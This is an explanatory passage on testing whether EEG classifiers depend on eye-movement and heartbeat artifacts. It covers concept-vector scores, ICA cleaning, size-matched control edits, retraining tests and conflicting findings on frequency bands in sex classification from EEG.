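Another approach starts with labelled examples of an artifact instead of a ranking. In *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to BENDR, a model pretrained on a large collection of hospital EEG. They had adapted BENDR to tell whether people were moving, or imagining moving, their left or right fist, using recordings from the public movement dataset that Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues later used. The adapted model kept BENDR's pretrained convolutional part but not its transformer, and reached a balanced accuracy of 83%.

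The method represents eye movements as a direction in the network's activations. Madsen and colleagues took four-second windows that annotators had labelled as eye movements, along with random windows of other EEG. They ran both through the network, recorded the activations in one layer, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Moving a window's activations along v makes them more like those of eye-movement windows.

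The next step is to measure how the output for a class responds to such a move:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the layer's activations for window x and h is the rest of the network, up to the output for that class. If S is positive, a small step towards "eye movement" raises the output. The score for the whole class is

score = (windows of the class with S > 0) / (all windows of the class).

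For example, if S is positive in 30 of 100 left-fist windows, the score is 0.3. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. Madsen and colleagues tested for significance by comparing the scores with those for vectors made from random windows.

The score counts windows regardless of effect size. S = 0.001 counts as much as S = 5, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can have an extreme score. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that this all-or-nothing counting can also make the score vary greatly between repetitions.

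For left-fist windows, the eye-movement score was significantly below 0.5, which means that in most of these windows, making the activations more like those of an eye movement reduced the evidence for the left fist. This suggests that the network is sensitive to eye movements, or to something that accompanies them in the labelled windows.

Madsen and colleagues point out that the score covers only left-fist windows, so it doesn't show that the network treats eye movements as a sign of the right fist. Eye movements could also reduce the evidence for the right fist in right-fist windows. An artifact that obscures the brain signal would reduce the evidence for both classes. This is plausible because they scaled each trial to the range from −1 to 1, so a large eye movement would shrink the brain signal in the same trial.

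The negative score also doesn't rule out a shortcut. If people glance towards the cue, the direction of the glance matters, but the annotators' label covered eye movements in general. A vector built from both leftward and rightward glances mostly represents what they have in common. The network could use leftward glances as strong evidence for the left fist and still have a negative score for eye movements overall.

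Testing separate vectors for leftward and rightward glances on both classes would be more informative. If the network uses the direction of gaze, the leftward vector should raise the output for the left fist and lower it for the right, and the rightward vector should do the opposite. If eye movements only obscure the brain signal, both vectors should lower the output for the correct class.

Such a test depends on how well the examples isolate the concept. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that a concept vector can be entangled with other concepts. For instance, if people in the eye-movement windows also tensed their facial muscles, the vector would represent both. Matching these windows with others from the same people and sessions, but without eye movements, would reduce this entanglement. The paper also warns that vectors for the same concept can have different effects in different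 layers.

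## Removing the artifact and testing the classifier again

Researchers can test a classifier's reliance on an artifact in two ways. In a frozen-network test, they remove the artifact from the input and keep the trained weights fixed, which shows whether the trained network responds to the artifact. In a retraining test, they clean all the data and train a new network, which shows whether a network can do the task without the artifact.

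Testing the original network on cleaned EEG can lead to a different conclusion than training a new network on it. A network trained on raw EEG may depend heavily on eye movements even though a new network could do almost as well with brain signals alone. A new network may also do worse on cleaned data even though the original did not use eye movements, because cleaning removed some brain signal too.

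### Testing one top-activating sample

For a sample like the drifting epoch in the sex study, a frozen-network test could have five steps:

1. Run ICA on the person's whole recording and identify the ocular components, preferably by comparing them with the EOG.
2. Recombine all the components without removing any, and run the epoch through the network. The logits should stay the same.
3. Set the ocular components to zero, recombine the rest and run the epoch again. Record both logits, the difference between them and the epoch's new rank.
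4. Make a control edit that changes the voltages by the same amount but doesn't resemble an eye movement.
5. Add the removed eye signal to ordinary epochs of both classes and record how their logits change.

The sex classifier's recordings are long enough for ICA, the first step. By the usual rule of thumb, ICA on 24 channels needs 20 × 24² = 11,520 time points, or 90 seconds at 128 Hz. Each child contributed about 170 seconds, which is enough, although a single two-second epoch would be far too short.

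Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG*, found a case where the second step mattered. As a control for edits to the spectrum, they split EEG into its frequencies and put it back together unchanged. Six of the seven foundation models they tested were as accurate as before, but BENDR's balanced accuracy fell from 0.781 to 0.500, which is chance level. They suspect that BENDR is unusually sensitive to tiny changes in the waveform, though an error in passing the reconstructed data to the model could have the same effect. Without this control, they might have concluded that BENDR relied on whatever they removed next.

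For the third step, researchers can rank the edited epoch against the original versions of all other epochs to see whether it would still have reached the top without the drift. They can also clean every epoch and rank them all again to see which ones activate the neuron most once the eye signals are gone.

If the network receives standardized epochs, removing a large drift before standardization makes the remaining brain signal larger after scaling, so the logit may change for that reason alone. Removing the drift after standardization keeps the brain signal at the size the network originally received.

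### Checking what the edit removed

An edit meant to remove an eye movement can also remove brain signal, or leave some of the eye movement behind. In the earlier example, a brain signal of 20 µV adds 2 to the logit and a drift of 200 µV adds 4. If ICA removes 95% of the drift and 30% of the brain signal, the logit falls from 6 to 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6. This drop of 4.4 is larger than the drift's contribution of 4, because 0.6 of the drop comes from lost brain signal.

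Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, propose examining the removed signal as well as the cleaned one. If y is the recorded EEG and x̂ the cleaned version, the removed signal is

â = y − x̂.

They compared nine neural networks for cleaning EEG on data in which they knew both the clean signal x and the artifact a. One of their measures is the relative error of the removed signal,

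‖â − a‖ / ‖a‖,

which is 0 if the program removed exactly the artifact. They also estimated how much brain signal had leaked into â. Two programs can produce equally accurate EEG overall while one leaves more artifact behind and the other removes more brain signal.

Nobody knows the true a for a real top-activating sample, but researchers can estimate how well their method works by adding a known eye signal to clean epochs from the same person, removing it and comparing â with what they added. They can also look at â. If it contains an alpha rhythm at the back of the head, the edit has probably removed brain signal.

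### Why the control edit must be equally large

A network may respond to the removal of a drift just because the input changed a lot. In the alpha experiment by Cao and colleagues, described earlier, removing the alpha band affected the models' internal features 7.33 times as much as the control edit, but only 1.42 times as much when the two edits were the same size. Both figures are averages over 27 configurations (three models, three datasets and three depths within each model).

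To match the edits, Cao and colleagues measured the size of each one by its squared relative distortion,

D = ‖x − x′‖² / ‖x‖²,

where x is the original trial and x′ the edited one. They then weakened the larger edit by blending the edited trial with the original:

x_blend = (1 − λ)x + λx′, with λ = √(D_small / D_large).

For example, if removing alpha gives a distortion of 0.64 and the control edit gives 0.04, then

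λ = √(0.04 / 0.64) = 0.25.

The researchers would therefore apply the alpha edit at a quarter of its strength. This changes every voltage a quarter as much, so the squared distortion falls to a sixteenth of its original value, or 0.04.

After this matching, the ratio was above 1 in 19 of the 27 configurations. It averaged 1.81 for one EEG model, 1.41 for the other and 1.02 for the image model.

The result also depends on how researchers define the size of a removal. When Cao and colleagues instead divided each full-strength result by the spectral energy removed, the ratio was 0.28, which would suggest that the models were less sensitive to alpha than to the control band. They also used only one control band, and another might have given a different ratio.

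The study measured how alpha activity affected internal features. It didn't test eye signals or measure class logits, so its results don't show how a sex classifier would respond to removing a drift. But the same problem arises with that classifier in a more extreme form.

### A control for a very large artifact

In an epoch with 20 µV of brain signal and a 200 µV drift, removing the drift gives a distortion of

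D = 200² / (200² + 20²) ≈ 0.99.

Removing a 10 µV alpha rhythm from the same epoch gives a distortion of about 0.0025. Matching the distortions of the two edits by blending would require a λ of about 0.05, which would remove only 10 µV of the 200 µV drift. This tests how the network responds to a slightly smaller drift, but it could respond quite differently to removing the whole drift, because a large change can switch many units on or off.

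A better control is to start from the cleaned epoch and add an equally large signal that doesn't look like an eye movement. One option is to take the drift and shuffle its channels. The shuffled drift has the same waveforms and total size, but its scalp map no longer fits an eye movement. The following logits are invented:

| Epoch | If the network responds to the eye pattern | If it responds to any large drift |
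|---|---|---|
| Brain signal and drift | 6 | 6 |
| Brain signal alone | 2 | 2 |
| Brain signal and shuffled drift | 2 | 6 |

Removing the drift lowers the logit from 6 to 2 in both cases, and only the last row distinguishes them. Shuffling the channels tests the scalp map. Using several shuffles helps, since a single one might happen to match one of the network's filters. Shuffling doesn't test the time course, but researchers could do that by keeping the map and replacing the slow drift with an equally large but faster wave.

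### Adding the eye signal to other epochs

After removing the drift to test its effect in one epoch, researchers can add it to ordinary epochs to test whether the effect is general. These epochs should contain little eye movement of their own, and some should come from the same person, because the same eye movement produces a slightly different scalp map on another person's head.

This step needs a control too, as Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026) found with epileptic seizures in *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*. They trained simple seizure classifiers on the outputs of frozen foundation models, then added artificial seizure patterns to seizure-free recordings from people not in the training data. They compared the effect with that of adding noise of equal power. The table shows the average change in predicted seizure probability for three of the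 five models.

| Model | Rhythmic seizure pattern | Spike-and-wave pattern | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVE | +0.113 | +0.097 | −0.053 |
| CBraMod | +0.036 | +0.080 | +0.040 |
| LaBraM | +0.131 | +0.055 | +0.115 |

The rhythmic pattern raised the probability most with LaBraM, but noise raised it almost as much, so the increase doesn't show that LaBraM recognizes seizures best. Only REVE clearly distinguished the seizure patterns from noise. The recordings came from four people, so the exact values may not hold for others.

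If the shuffled drift has little effect, the combined results of removing and adding the eye signal could mean the following for the drifting epoch.

| Removing the eye signal from the top epoch | Adding it to ordinary epochs of both classes | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Female logit hardly changes | Logits hardly change | Something else put the epoch at the top |
| Female logit falls | Female logit rises relative to the male logit | The network treats this eye movement as evidence for "female" |
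| Female logit falls | Both logits rise equally | The eye movement explains the rank but not the decision |
| Female logit falls | No consistent change | The effect depends on the rest of the epoch, or the edit removed brain signal |
| Female logit rises | Female logit falls | The epoch ranked high in spite of the eye movement |

If the shuffled drift raises the logits as much as the real one, the network is responding to large slow voltages in general.

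Researchers should also add the eye signal with its sign reversed, which imitates a movement in the opposite direction. If the original raises the female logit and the reversed version lowers it, the network responds to the direction of the movement. But the movement is a useful shortcut only if girls and boys move their eyes differently, so EOG-only decoding is still necessary.

Testing one epoch can't show how often eye movements affect the classifier. Repeating the test on the top 100 epochs and on 100 from the middle of the ranking would show whether the drifting epoch is typical.

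### Editing a whole test set

For years, researchers have edited the inputs of trained EEG networks. For example, *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* describes randomly changing the strength of different frequencies and correlating these changes with changes in the outputs before softmax. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) describes removing one frequency band from one channel and recording the change in the model's confidence. Such scores also need a correction for size.

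Researchers can edit every epoch in the test set and measure the effect on accuracy. Bindra and Panwar did this by flattening the overall slope of the EEG spectrum, the smooth decline in power from low to high frequencies, while keeping the peaks produced by rhythms. EEGNet's balanced accuracy fell from 0.939 to 0.502 when distinguishing wakefulness from sleep, but only from 0.744 to 0.739 when distinguishing imagined movements of the left and right fists.

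Eye movements may explain part of the sleep result. They add power at low frequencies, which makes the slope steeper, and people move their eyes differently when awake and asleep. One of the two channels was at the front of the head, and Bindra and Panwar didn't reject epochs with large voltages. They point out that their test can't identify the biological source of the slope.

Edited data can still contain useful information when a classifier's accuracy on them falls to chance. Bindra and Panwar also trained simple classifiers on flattened spectra, and in some tasks these recovered part of the lost accuracy. The original classifiers depended on the slope and would have needed retraining to use the remaining information.

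Researchers can also edit the network's internal activity instead of its input. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* applies this approach to 945 combinations of model, task and hand-crafted EEG feature. In 89.6% of them, a linear formula could predict the feature from the model's activity. In 68.6%, erasing the directions that carried the feature reduced performance significantly, and by more than erasing random directions did. So a network can represent a feature, such as an eye movement, without using it for the task. However, the random control matched the number of directions erased but not the size of the change to the activity. Directions that carry a prominent feature probably contain more of the activity than random ones, so in some of the 68.6%, performance may have dropped more because the edit was larger.

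### Retraining on cleaned data

Retraining a network on cleaned recordings avoids the problem of testing it on edited data unlike what it learned from. *EEG-based Decoding of Selective Visual Attention in Superimposed Videos* (2024) describes such a test for decoders that identify which of two overlapping videos a person is attending to. Regressing the EOG and gaze speed out of the EEG left decoding largely intact. The paper concludes that eye movements can help the decoder but aren't its main source of information, though it notes that these two signals don't capture everything about eye movements.

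*Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers* (Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed retraining test for sex classification. The study trained classifiers on hospital recordings from 1,140 adult patients and tested them on recordings from 142 others, all of which neurologists had labelled as normal. A program chose the 50 cleanest four-second segments from each recording, so even the "raw" data contained relatively few large artifacts.

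Jochmann and colleagues used a network with only about 6,400 weights, compared with 12.7 million in the 2021 sex classifier. It had 16 filters, each covering all 21 channels and 76 milliseconds. For each version of the data, they trained 30 networks from different starting weights. Each network classified a patient by a vote over the 50 segments.

| Data used for both training and testing | Balanced accuracy |
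|---|---|
| Raw EEG, 1–40 Hz | 78% |
| EEG after ICA | 74% |
| After ICA, one frequency band at a time | 70–74% |
| After ICA, with time points in random order | 68% |
| After ICA, with each channel shifted separately in time | 61% |
| Heart channel alone | 58% |

The last two results were not significantly better than chance. The others were.

Putting the time points in random order destroys every rhythm and waveform but keeps the scalp map at each instant. Shifting each channel by up to 200 milliseconds preserves the waveforms but breaks the scalp maps. Jochmann and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly used the scalp maps. Since no frequency band stood out, they suspect the maps differ because of anatomy, such as brain size, which affects how signals of any frequency spread through the head.

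This explanation is plausible, but a larger network might have found differences in the waveforms too. The recordings also mixed periods with eyes open, eyes closed and sometimes flashing lights, which could have hidden differences in particular rhythms. The shuffling test also doesn't rule out that the classifier used eye signals. Eye movements have a characteristic scalp map, so any eye signal that ICA missed would still be recognizable after shuffling. The single channels with the highest accuracy were at the front of the head, where leftover eye signals would be strongest, although signals from the front of the brain are strong there too.

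### Heartbeats in the raw recordings

Jochmann and colleagues also calculated which moments of the EEG contributed most to the output. In raw recordings, relevance was concentrated around heartbeats. After ICA, it was spread evenly over time.

Part of this concentration could come from the size of the heart signal. The network kept only the strongest match to each filter in every 300-millisecond window, and the relevance score multiplied the filter's weights by the voltages. Both steps favour sharp peaks. The relevance score therefore shows that heartbeats contributed to the output, but not how much they helped distinguish the sexes.

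The heart channel alone gave only 58% accuracy. Jochmann and colleagues suggest that the sex difference might arise as the heart's signal travels through the body to the scalp, so that a single heart channel wouldn't contain it. Similarly, boys and girls might move their eyes in the same way, but the resulting voltages could spread differently over their heads. An EOG-only classifier might then fail even though a network with all the EEG channels could use the eye signals to recognize sex.

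### Why a four-point drop isn't the artifact's share

The contributions of different signals to accuracy don't simply add up, so a 4-point drop after removing the artifacts doesn't mean that they accounted for 4 of the 78 percentage points, or 4 of the 28 above guessing. Suppose a network could reach 70% with artifacts alone, 74% with brain signals alone and 78% with both. Removing the artifacts would lower accuracy by 4 points and removing the brain signals by 8, but together these account for only 12 of the 28 points above guessing. The other 16 come from information that both sources contain, so they can't be assigned to either.

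The drop also doesn't show how much the networks trained on raw data relied on artifacts. Jochmann and colleagues cleaned both the training and the test data, so the 74% comes from new networks. Measuring the original networks' reliance would have required testing them on cleaned data without retraining. If they had scored 77%, their accuracy would have depended little on what ICA removed. A score of 60% would suggest either that they relied on it heavily or that they did worse because the cleaned data differed from their training data. A control edit of equal size would help distinguish the two.

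ICA removed heart and eye components together, about two per recording on average, so the drop can't be divided between heart and eyes. Some of the drop may come from losing brain signal that was in those components. Some artifacts may also have remained in the cleaned data and contributed to the 74%.

4% of 142 patients is about six people. The accuracy of the 30 networks had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in both conditions. Jochmann and colleagues tested whether each result was better than chance, but don't report a test of the difference between raw and cleaned data.

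Cleaning can even raise accuracy. *Online Mental Stress Detection Using Frontal-channel EEG Recordings in a Classroom Scenario* (2024) reports that adding ICA to the preprocessing raised the accuracy of a simple linear classifier from 72.8% to 79.4%. This change doesn't measure how much of the accuracy came from artifacts, since that amount would be negative. More likely, the artifacts had obscured useful signals. In another dataset, the same benefit could offset the loss of eye-movement cues, so accuracy might stay the same even though the original network relied on them.

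### Beta, theta or no particular band

Studies of sex classification disagree about which frequencies matter. Van Putten and colleagues trained the network that inspired the 2021 classifier and reached 81% accuracy on adults. They synthesized inputs that strongly activated its filters. From the third layer onwards, these inputs had the most power in the beta range, 12–25 Hz. A simple classifier using only each channel's beta power reached 70%, so beta power didn't fully explain the network's accuracy.

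*Predicting Sex From EEG* (Bučková, Brunovský and colleagues, 2020) tested the beta finding on 134 patients with depression. It measured relative beta power, the share of a person's total EEG power in the beta band. Women had a significantly larger share than men both before and after four weeks of treatment. A classifier based on this number alone was 77% accurate before treatment and 70% after.

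Those accuracies are less impressive than they look, because 93 of the 134 patients were women, so always guessing "woman" would be right 69% of the time. When Bučková and colleagues repeatedly drew samples with equal numbers of men and women, the accuracies averaged 69% and 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports a real difference in relative beta power. But they didn't test the other bands, so the study doesn't show that beta is the best one. Relative beta power also rises when slow activity falls, so men could have lower relative beta power simply because their recordings contain more slow eye movements. Absolute beta power, which doesn't have this problem, gave slightly lower accuracies of 68% and 66% in the full, unbalanced group.

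The 2021 study pointed to theta instead, and Jochmann and colleagues found no special band. *Advancing EEG prediction with deep learning and uncertainty estimation* reused the children's dataset from the 2021 study and trained a separate network on each band. Every band reached around 90% accuracy in its best run, but delta, theta and low beta (12–20 Hz) did so most consistently.

| Study | Participants | Treatment of eye signals | Method | Bands |
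|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Putten and colleagues | 1,308 healthy adults, aged 18–98 | EOG regression | Synthetic inputs | Beta |
| Bučková and colleagues | 134 adults with depression, aged 18–65 | General removal of large bursts | Test of beta power only | Beta |
| Truong and colleagues | 1,574 children and young people | No specific correction | Synthetic inputs and average spectra | Theta |
| Jochmann and colleagues | 1,282 adult patients | ICA | Retraining on each band | None in particular |
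| *Advancing EEG prediction* | 1,780 children and young people | No specific correction described | Retraining on each band | All, with delta, theta and low beta most consistent |

Age is one possible reason for the disagreement, because sex differences in brain rhythms may change during childhood. *Advancing EEG prediction* also names its participants' young age as a possible explanation.

The studies also treated eye signals differently. Van Putten and colleagues removed much of the eye activity before training, which would have left their network with fewer slow signals from the eyes. Truong and colleagues applied no such correction, so their network could still use slow eye movements. But eye movements can't explain all the information at low frequencies, because Jochmann and colleagues reached 73% with either delta or theta alone after removing ocular components with ICA. Beta activity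 can also contain muscle artifacts, which EOG regression doesn't reliably remove.

The participants' state also differed between the datasets. Bučková and colleagues used sounds to rouse patients who became drowsy, which would have limited differences in theta activity and slow eye movements. The 2021 study describes no such control, while the hospital recordings included a mix of states.

Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. Truong and colleagues penalized rapid changes, which reduces beta activity in synthetic inputs, whereas van Putten and colleagues don't mention such a penalty. The two methods could therefore emphasize different bands even in identical networks. However, each group also found sex differences in real EEG in the band it emphasized.

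Retraining on single bands tests something different from synthesizing inputs. A network might rely mostly on beta when all frequencies are available but learn to use theta when it receives nothing else. So even if every band contains useful information, a particular network may still rely mostly on one.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train four networks of the same type, using EEG from children and from adults, with and without eye signals removed, and examine them all with the same method. If theta stood out in both of the children's networks but in neither of the adults', age would be the likely reason. If it stood out only in the networks trained on data that still contained eye signals, eye movements would be the more likely source, although removing those signals might also have removed theta activity from the front of the brain.
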